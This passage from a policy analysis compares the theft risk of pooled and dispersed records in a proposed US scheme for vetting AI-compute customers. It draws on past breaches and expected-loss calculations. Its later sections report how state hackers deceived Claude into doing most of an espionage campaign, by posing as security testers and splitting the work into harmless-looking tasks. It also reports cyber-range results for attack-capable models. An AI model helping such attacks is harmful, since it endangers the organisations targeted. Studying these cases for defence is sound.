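10^15 × 0.2 × 15.6 million × 30,000 = 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The provider supports this figure with billing and utilisation records.

| Holder | What it has on Kestrel Bay | Does it have this today? |
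|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The customer file, bills and usage records | Mostly |
| Screening service | Names of the company, its owners and its directors, if it keeps its searches | No |
| Auditor | Its report and the documents behind it | No |
| BIS platform | The report, forms, supporting materials and FLOP totals | No |
| Providers' information-sharing platform | Some key indicators, perhaps the name and total use | No |

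There are now full or partial copies of the file in five places instead of one. If Kestrel Bay rented from three providers, and each used a different auditor and screening service, the number would be

3 × 3 + 2 = 11 places,

compared with three today. If the providers all used the same auditor and the same screening service, it would be seven. Chip sellers that keep records under the November 2026 rule could add more.

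If the scheme passed only conclusions to regulators, the signed forms would be enough. Uploading the supporting materials means that BIS would also hold much of the evidence. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some extent on documents from the companies under scrutiny, and these documents could be false. Officials therefore need some way to check what the forms say.

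They could do this by asking for the evidence behind a random sample. If BIS examined one form in 20, a provider that falsified 50 forms would face a

1 − 0.95^50 = 92%

chance that BIS would examine at least one of them. An official might not recognise a good forgery, but that is equally true if BIS holds everything. With sampling, BIS would collect only about 5% of the supporting materials, and could return or delete them afterwards.

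### Theft is missing from the plans

Neither the August report nor Alvarez & Marsal's paper discusses what would happen if someone stole the records its scheme creates. Grunewald's published summary of the March proposal doesn't mention this either.

Avellar and Grunewald rate their methods against three kinds of adversary: state-linked organisations that want restricted computing, companies that hide behind shells, and brokers who smuggle chips. All three want chips or computing rather than files. Avellar and Grunewald recommend encrypting the video from remote inspections so that nobody can replace it with a fake. They also mention giving auditors secure access to shipping data, and suggest limiting some checks to customers above a certain size, which would keep many small companies out of the files. But their report contains no rules on how long to keep records, who may search them or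 what to do after a breach. They would also entrust the platform to an agency whose technology they describe as outdated.

Alvarez & Marsal says much more about security, but its recommendations concern the sites it oversees. It recommends fingerprint or similar checks at the door, separated networks and background checks on staff, and it calls the theft of trained models an unsolved problem. It recognises that checking what customers do with the chips conflicts with their confidentiality. Its partial answer is confidential computing, which isolates a customer's work from the provider. None of this protects the consultant's own laptops and reports. The firm planned a technical annex for autumn 2026, but did not list theft of the consultant's files among the threats the annex would cover.

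The March proposal would be the easiest to fix. BIS would approve each auditor's plan, so it could reject any plan that did not explain how the auditor would protect its files. It could also penalise an auditor that failed to carry out its plan.

### The Treasury's case files

A break-in at the US Treasury in 2024 showed the risk of a regulator holding sensitive case files itself. Its sanctions office decides which foreign companies and people Americans may not do business with. The Treasury also leads the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which looks for security risks in foreign investments. Both bodies have to discuss suspicious companies before those companies know about it.

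The hackers got in through BeyondTrust, a supplier whose software lets support staff work on an employee's computer remotely. They first exploited an undisclosed flaw in another company's application to reach part of BeyondTrust's cloud account, according to The Hacker News' *BeyondTrust Zero-Day Breach* (2025). There they obtained a digital key that worked on a separate account, and they used the key to reset passwords for the support service. The breach affected 17 customers of that service.

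BeyondTrust noticed unusual activity at one customer on 2 December and cancelled the key three days later, Cybersecurity Dive reports. The company alerted the Treasury on 8 December, according to a letter to lawmakers quoted in KSL's *US Treasury says Chinese hackers stole documents in 'major incident'*.

By then the hackers had got into more than 400 computers and over 3,000 files, according to an internal report described by American Banker. That is only seven or eight files per computer, but the hackers seem to have chosen them carefully, focusing on sanctions, intelligence and international affairs. Tech Monitor adds that some of the files concerned CFIUS and law-enforcement investigations.

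Current and former officials thought China would most want to know which Chinese companies the US was considering for sanctions, according to KMAJ's *Chinese Hackers Targeted Treasury’s Sanctions Office*. A company that knew it was on the list could move its money before the order came out. If the red-flag notes on BIS's platform leaked, a front company renting AI chips could likewise finish its work early, or close its account and start again under another name.

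The US Treasury blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group for hacking it. In January 2025 it imposed sanctions on a Shanghai-based hacker, Yin Kecheng, who it said was affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, according to AFP's *US targets China-linked 'cyber actor' over Treasury hack* (2025). The Chinese embassy repeated its denial that China engages in hacking, KION reports.

Encrypting the stored files would probably not have helped much, since the hackers had taken over computers on which employees read them. Keeping classified systems separate seems to have worked better, because the hackers did not get into the Treasury's classified systems. The files they reached were sensitive but unclassified, so employees could keep them on ordinary computers. The notes on BIS's platform would probably be unclassified too, because private auditors would write them and companies would upload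 them over the internet.

### Taking the file apart

A vetting body could protect Kestrel Bay's file better by treating each part differently. None of the three papers does this, so the choices in this table are inferences from the fields in the August report and from earlier breaches. The first row covers details that are not among the report's fields but might appear in supporting materials.

| Part of the file | Possible safeguard | What it costs in detection |
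|---|---|---|
| Passport scans, birth dates, home addresses | Drop them; the auditor views them at the provider and records only that it has done so | The body cannot notice the same forged passport at two providers |
| Names of owners and directors | Replace them with codes unless the customer looks suspicious | The body misses people who spell their names differently |
| Company papers and ownership charts | Delete them after the decision | Reopening a case means going back to the provider |
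| Declared purpose | Keep only a category, such as training or research | Implausible stories are harder to spot |
| Address of the data centre | Keep only the country | The body cannot tell that a site is too small for the chips it supposedly houses |
| FLOP totals | Keep them, but leave the billing records with the provider | A false total is harder to catch |
| Red flags and risk ratings | Keep them offline | Software cannot compare them with new applications |
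| List matching codes to names | Split it between two holders | Looking up a name takes longer |

Dropping the passport scans is the easiest choice, because they are very useful to a thief and the body seldom needs them after someone has checked them. Replacing names with codes is harder. The codes could work like CAT's customer codes, with a secret value added so that a thief could not identify customers by testing likely names. But Wei Zhang and Zhang Wei would have different codes, even though a person reading the names would see that they might belong to the same man. People who set up several front companies would exploit this. The body might therefore keep readable names for customers with unresolved red flags or very large orders, and codes for everyone else.

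Deleting documents helps most against an intruder who gets in and out quickly. If the body vets 100 new customers a month and never deletes anything, it will have 6,000 files after five years. If it deletes the documents three months after receiving them, it will have only 300 at any time. But an intruder who stayed for 343 days, like the second one at OPM, would see roughly another 1,100 files arrive. He could copy 1,400 files, compared with 7,100 if the body kept everything. Deletion would still prevent most of the loss, but a smaller share of it the longer he went unnoticed.

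If the body deleted documents, it could request them again from the provider, but only while the provider still had them. Unless providers had to keep records after an account closed, as proposed in 2024, a front company could close its account and hope that both copies would soon disappear.

Rounding the FLOP totals would achieve little, because a spy needs to know only that Kestrel Bay used about 10^26 FLOP, while a regulator adding up several accounts needs a reasonably exact figure. Hiding the timing of runs would protect more. A half-yearly total shows that a large run may have taken place within those six months, but the billing records could show the week it began. If those records stayed with the provider, an auditor could check the sums there and confirm the total.

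A drawback of half-yearly reporting is that a 90-day run that began on 1 January would end three months before the first report was due. A provider could send an immediate warning when a customer seemed likely to cross a threshold. A spy with access to the body's system would also learn about the run, but only for the few customers that regulators most needed to know about.

The body could keep the red flags and risk ratings on a computer with no connection to any network. Staff would have to enter new notes by hand and go to the computer to read them, which would be inconvenient but manageable for a few dozen suspicious customers. Suppliers would also have to repair the computer in person instead of using a remote tool like BeyondTrust's.

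Splitting the list of names between two holders can mean more than giving half of it to each. Suppose the body wants to record that code 4471 belongs to customer 37. It picks a random number from 0 to 99, say 81, and gives it to the first holder. It gives the second holder 56, because

81 + 56 = 137,

and the last two digits are 37. Neither number reveals anything about the customer without the other. The same method works for much longer numbers, including the key to an encrypted file. One holder could be the vetting body and the other an auditor or a court. A thief would have to rob both, although this would be no harder than robbing one if both relied on the same supplier for their logins.

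### Searches, attack tests and warnings

A daily limit on searches would slow down a thief who had stolen an employee's login. If each analyst could open 20 files a day, copying the files of 1,000 customers through one account would take 50 days, and the unusual pattern might raise an alarm well before then. But copying the files of the 40 largest developers would take only two days. The body would need a stricter rule for these files, such as requiring a second employee's approval each time someone opened one. This would delay analysts somewhat, but they would still detect as much as before if a colleague was always available to approve.

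The automatic checks in the August report could not work under a limit of 20 files a day, because software that compares every upload with every licence has to read them all. A thief would therefore want the software's login more than any analyst's. The body could run the software on a separate machine that accepted files and released only a list of mismatches.

Outside experts should also attack the system regularly, with permission, to find its weaknesses before a foreign service does. A useful test would start from positions that real intruders have reached, such as a provider's stolen login or a supplier's support tool. The testers could work on a copy filled with invented customers, so that they would not see real customers' files. BIS could make passing such a test a condition of accreditation. Otherwise, auditors that compete on price would be tempted to spend less on security, which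 their clients cannot easily judge. The tests would not weaken detection, though small auditors might find them expensive.

Auditors, consultants and suppliers also need a clear duty to report breaches, because each of them might lose business by admitting one. Fortune's *Treasury Department says a China state-sponsored cyberattack gained access to workstations* (2024) reports that BeyondTrust alerted the Treasury six days after the first sign of trouble, and that the Treasury told Congress 22 days later, on 30 December. AI developers would want to know sooner. A rule might give custodians a day to tell regulators and a week to tell the companies named in their files, whichever part of the network the intruder entered.

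Regulators should be able to extend the one-week deadline for a fixed period, because investigators sometimes want to watch an intruder before expelling him, as OPM did in 2014. Every customer should receive the same letter, so that a front company can't tell from the wording that the body suspects it. If BIS ran the platform itself, it should also have to report breaches to someone outside the bureau, such as the Commerce Department's inspector general, because an agency has little reason to disclose its own failure quickly.

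## Pooled and dispersed records compared, with a calculation

Good safeguards would make a theft from a vetting body less likely, but the records might still be safer if they stayed with the compute providers. Eight of the breaches described so far give some evidence on this.

| Case | Custodians | Way in | Dwell time | Share of the records lost | Other copies | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
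| OPM | 1, plus contractors | A contractor's stolen login | 343 days | Probably nearly all files since 2000 | Some, at contractors | Two-factor logins; another agency took over the store |
| Equifax | 1 of 3 large bureaus | Unpatched public flaw | About 76 days | Identity data on over half of US adults, but probably not the main credit files | Yes, at lenders and rival bureaus | A settlement of at least $575 million; $1 billion for security |
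| Anthem | 1 | Phishing email | 343 days | Data on 78.8 million people | Probably, at employers | A $16 million settlement |
| Starwood | 1 | Malware on a web server | 1,502 days | 339 million guest records | Unclear | An £18.4 million British fine |
| US phone and internet companies | At least 9 | Unpatched public flaws, trusted links | 3 to 5 years for the whole campaign | Perhaps under 1% of Americans | Few | The regulator imposed security duties, then withdrew them |
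| Microsoft email | 22 organisations with one supplier | Stolen signing key | At least 31 days | A tiny part of what the key could open | Some, with correspondents | Microsoft replaced its keys and fixed the flaw |
| US Treasury | 1 of 17 affected customers of one supplier | Stolen supplier key | Unclear | Over 3,000 files | Unclear | US sanctions on an alleged hacker |
| Mercor | 1 | Poisoned free software | Up to 6 days | A very small part, according to Mercor | Yes, at many clients | Meta stopped using it |

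Intruders usually got in through a contractor, a complaints website, a subsidiary, a supplier or a neighbouring company, then moved from there to the valuable files. As far as anyone has shown, only the Microsoft and Treasury intruders needed an undisclosed flaw. At OPM, Equifax and the phone companies, a precaution that already existed would have stopped the intruders or made their work much harder.

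Spreading records among many custodians did not lead to faster discovery. OPM, Equifax, Anthem and Starwood, which each held a large store alone, took between 76 days and four years to notice a thief, and the phone companies were no quicker. The clearest difference is that Equifax lost far more data than the phone companies did, although some of that gap probably reflects what the hackers wanted.

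None of the eight custodians seems to have responded by keeping far fewer records. The SEC did reduce the data CAT holds, but not in response to any known breach of CAT.

### Breaches that never make the news

Nobody could work out from this table how likely a breach is, because every organisation in it had one. If 100 custodians kept similar stores for ten years and four of them lost their records, the yearly chance of a breach would be

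4 ÷ (100 × 10) = 0.4%,

but a table of famous breaches would list only those four.

Such a table would also miss breaches that custodians never noticed. In 2017, it would have counted Starwood as safe, although intruders had been in its systems for three years. Even for a custodian that would notice a breach, a clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. With a 39% chance of a breach each year, a custodian would get through six years without one about one time in 20 (0.61^6 ≈ 0.05).

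Publicity probably makes pooling look worse than it is. The theft of a tenth of a store gets less coverage than the theft of the whole, and few people would remember the break-ins at KeyPoint and USIS if OPM's files had not been stolen too. Undetected spying makes both pooled and dispersed records look safer than they are, and it is hard to say for which the effect is larger.

### What each arrangement would lose

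Suppose ten compute providers each hold a tenth of the records, and each independently has a 5% chance of a breach in any year. A vetting body that holds all the records has a 2% chance. The complete set is worth 100 units to a thief, and the loss from a breach equals the thief's gain. These inputs are illustrative and were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and nobody has measured them.

If the value simply adds up, each provider's records are worth 10, and the expected yearly loss with dispersed records is

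10 providers × 5% × 10 = 5.

If the vetting body's pool replaces the providers' copies, the loss is

2% × 100 = 2.

If the pool is an extra copy, a thief can rob either the body or the providers. In 2% of years he takes everything from the body, and the providers' copies add nothing. In the other 98% the providers still lose 5 on average, so the total is

2% × 100 + 98% × 5 = 6.9.

Linkage changes these figures. If it makes the value grow with the square of the share stolen, for example, records from one provider are worth 100 × (1/10)^2 = 1, those from two are worth 4, and the full set is still worth 100.

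| Providers robbed in a year | Probability | Value stolen | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 31.5% | 1 | 0.315 |
| 2 | 7.5% | 4 | 0.299 |
| 3 | 1.0% | 9 | 0.094 |
| 4 or more | 0.1% | 16 or more | 0.017 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.725 |

The loss is still 2 if the pool replaces the providers' copies, because a thief who breaks into it gets the full set. If the pool is an extra copy, the loss is 2 + 98% × 0.725 = 2.71.

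| Arrangement | Yearly loss if value adds up | Yearly loss with linkage |
|---|---|---|
| Dispersed records | 5 | 0.725 |
| Pool that replaces the providers' copies | 2 | 2 |
| Pool as an extra copy | 6.9 | 2.71 |

The extra copy is the worst arrangement in both columns and also the most likely, since providers would keep their billing records. A pool could replace providers' copies only for data they can do without, such as passport scans. These figures exclude the benefit of catching a customer that splits a training run. That benefit would have to outweigh the extra loss.

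The value could also grow more slowly than the share stolen. A thief who cares about only three or four famous developers may have little interest in more records after the first successful theft. If the value grew with the square root of the share, one provider's records would be worth 32, and the average annual loss under dispersal would be 13.9, nearly seven times the loss from a pool that replaced the copies. Linkage seems the better assumption for customers who hide behind several companies, and the square root seems better for a developer that rents openly from one provider.

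Providers are also unequal in size. If four of the ten held 90% of the records, the dispersed loss with linkage would rise from 0.725 to about 1.2. If one provider held 60% and the other nine shared the rest, the loss would be about 2, and dispersal would no longer have an advantage over the replacing pool.

### Failures that hit every provider, and ten years of theft

The calculation assumes that the providers' breaches are independent, which makes the loss of all ten in one year almost impossible. A shared supplier could change that. Let c be the yearly chance of a common failure that exposes all ten at once. With linkage, dispersal is as bad as the replacing pool when

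100c + 0.725 × (1 − c) = 2,

which gives

c = 1.275 ÷ 99.275 = 1.28%,

or about once in 78 years. That is a demanding standard for an industry in which many companies might use the same login service. A failure that exposed only five of the ten providers could happen about once in 21 years before dispersal lost its advantage. But this comparison assumes that the vetting body escapes the common failure. If it uses the same supplier, it loses everything on the same day, and its advantage disappears.

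The phone companies suggest that independence is a poor assumption even without a shared supplier. If the three national carriers had each faced an independent 5% yearly chance, each would have had a 23% chance of a breach within five years, and the chance of all three having one would have been

0.23^3 = about 1%.

Salt Typhoon broke into all three. This example somewhat exaggerates the problem because it is a famous breach. But a government that wants a certain kind of record will usually try several of the companies that hold it.

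Time also erodes the advantage of dispersal. Over ten years, the chance of at least one breach at the vetting body is

1 − 0.98^10 = 18%.

For any one provider it is 1 − 0.95^10 = 40%, so a patient thief would rob about four of the ten. If stolen records keep their value and he adds each haul to the last, the average value of his collection is the variance of the number of providers robbed plus the square of its average:

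10 × 0.401 × 0.599 + 4.01^2 = 18.5.

| Years of theft | Dispersed records | Replacing pool | Pool as an extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 9.6 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 33.4 |

After ten years, dispersed records and a pool that replaces them are almost equally secure. This matters most for identity records, which hardly age. Dispersal protects workload records better, because they go out of date too fast for a thief to collect them over ten years.

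### Would one custodian have better defences than ten?

The calculation depends most on the assumed chances of 5% and 2%, which reflect the common argument that one custodian can afford better security than ten small ones. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) provides a way to test this argument. In its model, a custodian spends on security until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of expected loss.

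One of the formulas they consider, in its simplest form, is

chance of a breach = v ÷ (1 + kz),

where v is the chance without any protection, z is the amount spent and k is how well the money works. If a breach would cost the custodian L, the cheapest choice of z leaves it with a breach chance of √(v ÷ kL). A custodian with ten times as much to lose would therefore choose a chance lower by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. If a provider's chance is 5%, the pool's would be

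5% ÷ 3.2 = 1.6%,

which is close to the 2% assumed above. The pool would spend a little over three times as much as one provider, or about a third of what the ten spend together. On this formula, pooling is both cheaper and safer.

Gordon and Loeb also found that, for the two families of formulas they studied, a custodian should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without protection. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that this limit does not hold for other plausible formulas, so it is a rule of thumb at best.

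L is only the custodian's own loss, which at Equifax was much smaller than the harm to the people in its files. If a vetting body bore only a tenth of the harm from a theft, it would protect its store as if it were a tenth as valuable, and its chance of a breach would go back up to 5%. OPM held the most sensitive store in the table and spent very little on protecting it. A pool can afford better protection than a small provider can, but it won't necessarily buy that protection.

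Amazon, Microsoft and Google already spend more on security than a new vetting body could. If the chance of a breach were 1% for each provider and 5% for the body, the expected loss from dispersed records would be 1 if value adds up and 0.11 with linkage, against 5 for a pool that replaced them. The 5% figure is more plausible for young specialists and resellers. A pool might therefore be safer than some providers but more dangerous than the ones that hold most of the records.

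Gordon and Loeb's formula also leaves out the attacker's reaction. A spy who knows that one organisation has every AI developer's file will try harder to get in. Suppose his chance of success is his share of all the effort, his own and the defender's, and he keeps adding effort as long as it pays. His chance then works out at

1 − √(d ÷ V),

where d is the defender's effort and V is what the records are worth to him. Only the ratio matters. A pool worth ten times as much as one provider's records needs ten times the defence to be equally safe, which the ten providers' combined budget would just cover. With linkage the full set is worth 100 times as much as a tenth of it, so even the combined budget would be far too small.

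The true result is probably somewhere between these two. A foreign service doesn't add effort indefinitely, because it has a limited number of good hackers and many other targets. But the calculation above favors the pool too much, because it treats the pool's 2% as fixed however much a thief might want its contents.

### The least careful member

In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), the economist Hal Varian compared three kinds of system, in which safety depends on the members' combined effort, on the member who tries hardest, or on the least careful member. He found that adding members makes a system more reliable when their efforts add up and less reliable when safety depends on the least careful one.

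Dispersed records mostly avoid the problem of the weakest member. A careless provider endangers its own customers' files but not its competitors'. A pool can create the problem if every provider has a login that gives access to the whole store, as OPM's contractors did. With ten such providers, the pool's chance of a breach would be

1 − 0.98 × 0.95^10 = 41%

a year instead of 2%. If a provider's login could only submit records, the figure would stay near 2%. No other design choice discussed here changes the result so much.

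Keeping copies of a file in more places raises the risk of theft, because a thief needs only one copy. Kestrel Bay, the invented developer that rented from three providers, had its details in eleven places. If each place had a 2% chance of a breach in a given year, the chance that a thief would get at least some of those details that year would be 1 − 0.98^11, or about 20%.

Warnings about intruders are closer to Varian's case in which security depends on the member who tries hardest, since one vigilant provider can warn all the others even if their records stay dispersed.

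### When attacks become cheap

Attacking ten companies used to take far more skilled labour than attacking one, and small providers may have escaped attention for that reason. The assumed 5% can be split into two parts to show this. Suppose a provider has a one-in-five chance of a serious attack in a given year, and one attack in four succeeds:

20% × 25% = 5%.

A vetting body would be an obvious target, so its 2% annual chance of a breach might mean that it faces an attack every year and repels 98% of them. If attacks took so little effort that attackers could try them on everyone, each provider's chance of a breach would rise to 25%, while the body's would stay at 2%.

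| Each provider's yearly chance of a breach | Dispersed records, with linkage | Replacing pool at 2% | Pool as an extra copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 10.4% | 2.0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 25% | 8.1 | 2 | 10.0 |

The providers' chance only has to roughly double for dispersal to lose its advantage over the replacing pool. The extra copy is still the worst choice, but it now adds only about a quarter to an already high loss.

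AI models have begun to make attacks cheaper in this way. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Claude, Anthropic's model, against about 30 targets, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful. They told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences, and split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless on its own.

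Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the hands-on work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding a flaw and building an exploit, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In another, it searched a stolen database for two to six hours, and a person spent five to twenty minutes approving what to take. If people do only 10–20% of the work, the same team can attack five to ten times as many targets, which is about the increase assumed in the table. Five successes out of 30 would be 17%, a little below the 25% assumed there.

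Claude's output also included fabricated claims, such as passwords that did not work and public information presented as important discoveries, so the hackers had to check it. Anthropic is the only source for most of this account, and it can see only how people use its own model. It also has a commercial interest in showing that Claude is capable and useful for defence. But later tests by others make its account more credible.

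In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimated that the length of hacking task a model could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its previous estimate of eight months. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, two newer models then exceeded both trends. At 4.7 months per doubling, the tasks become about six times as long in a year, so even a careful January estimate of the chance of a breach could be badly out of date by December.

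Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the networks in AISI's early tests were small and had no defences, so AISI spent five months building a harder one, called Zero Energy. It expected no model released in 2026 to beat the new network, but on 1 December 2026 it announced that two OpenAI models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that it finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Nobody had deliberately built an attack route into the network, so the models had to find their own.

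The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, attempts on ten compute providers would cost

10 × $168 = $1,680,

a little over half of what one chip inspection would cost under Grunewald's proposal. The median for GPT-6 Astra, released only months earlier, was $429.

A real provider should be harder to steal data from than Zero Energy. No security staff were watching the network, and AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up also let the models start closer to their goal than AISI intended. AISI also disabled the safeguards that restrict hacking in the public versions, according to its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that in another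 test, run with OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems. That was a big improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 34, but GPT-6 Astra still failed 62% of the challenges.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless thinks Zero Energy may be more secure than many real networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The safeguards may not help for long either, because the NCSC expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

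Cheaper computing also affects how much harder a spy can usefully try against a rich target. AISI found that each doubling of a model's budget raises its success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling added five percentage points, a spy who spent ten times as much on a vetting body as on one provider would gain

3.3 doublings × 5 = about 17 points.

That is serious for a body that relies on a 2% chance, but much less than a tenfold increase. AISI's tests had few or no active defenders, so the real gain could be smaller.

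### Attacks already under way

State hackers are using such tools outside the laboratory. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists Salt Typhoon among the groups that use ARTEX, a free program in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks. ARTEX works with almost any language model, including open-weight ones without safeguards, so no single AI company can block it.

Automation has also made common failures more dangerous. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports that hackers used ARTEX in an attack on the software supplier ConnectWise, then tried to log in to more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 business accounts. In 2023, someone who stole a supplier's key still needed people to decide which accounts to open with it. An AI system could try them all before the supplier cancelled the key.

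The program is easy to notice because it sends bursts of requests faster than any person could. But a quick theft may be over before anyone reacts. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a case in which an AI agent went from searching public code for passwords to taking data from a company's cloud store in five minutes. The files of 40 AI developers would be small enough to take in that time. To follow their training runs from week to week, however, the thief would have to stay in the system or keep returning, and the bursts of requests would probably expose him.

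AI also makes records easier to link. In the 2025 campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, work that analysts would once have done by hand. It could presumably also guess that two shell companies whose directors' names differ slightly belong to the same person. The linkage column of the calculation is therefore becoming more realistic, while the low chances used for its dispersed figure are becoming less realistic.

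These attacks also reach central government systems. On 25 November 2026 Canada's foreign ministry discovered a breach of the online system that companies use to get export permits. Officials linked it to hackers with AI tools, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The system resembles the compliance platform that Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to build, since both take sensitive company information over the internet. Canada had not identified the attackers or said whether they took anything, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Even so, the case is a reason to doubt that a pool's chance of a breach would stay at 2% while everyone else's rose. If the providers' chance were 25%, dispersal would become the better choice again only if the pool's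 chance passed 8.1%.

### Defenders with the same models

Custodians can use AI to find their own flaws before a spy does. When AISI used several models to test its own research platform, one found a way for an ordinary user to reach other users' work and data. The attack had several steps and was not obvious, but finding it cost less than £150. AISI fixed the problem. Computing for the whole exercise cost less than £1,000.

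Skilled staff were the main expense, because the models produced many false or trivial reports and AISI needed its most experienced engineers to pick out the important ones. This favours custodians with good security staff. A vetting body would need experts to sort such reports for one system, while ten providers would each need them for their own. The big cloud companies have those experts, but a small reseller may not.

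Access to the models could also be uneven. OpenAI offers approved defenders a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on hacking work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). A vetting body set up with government support would probably qualify easily. Compute providers should qualify too, and they would have a strong case for early access if a government expected them to protect records that foreign spies want.

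Finding flaws helps only if organisations fix them, and the NCSC now tells them to patch within hours rather than days, far faster than Equifax or the phone companies did. If better defences cut the success rate of attacks on providers from 25% to 10%, the expected loss from dispersed records with linkage would fall from 8.1 to 1.9, slightly below that of the replacing pool. But this figure holds only if all ten providers improve, including those that have never had their own security team.
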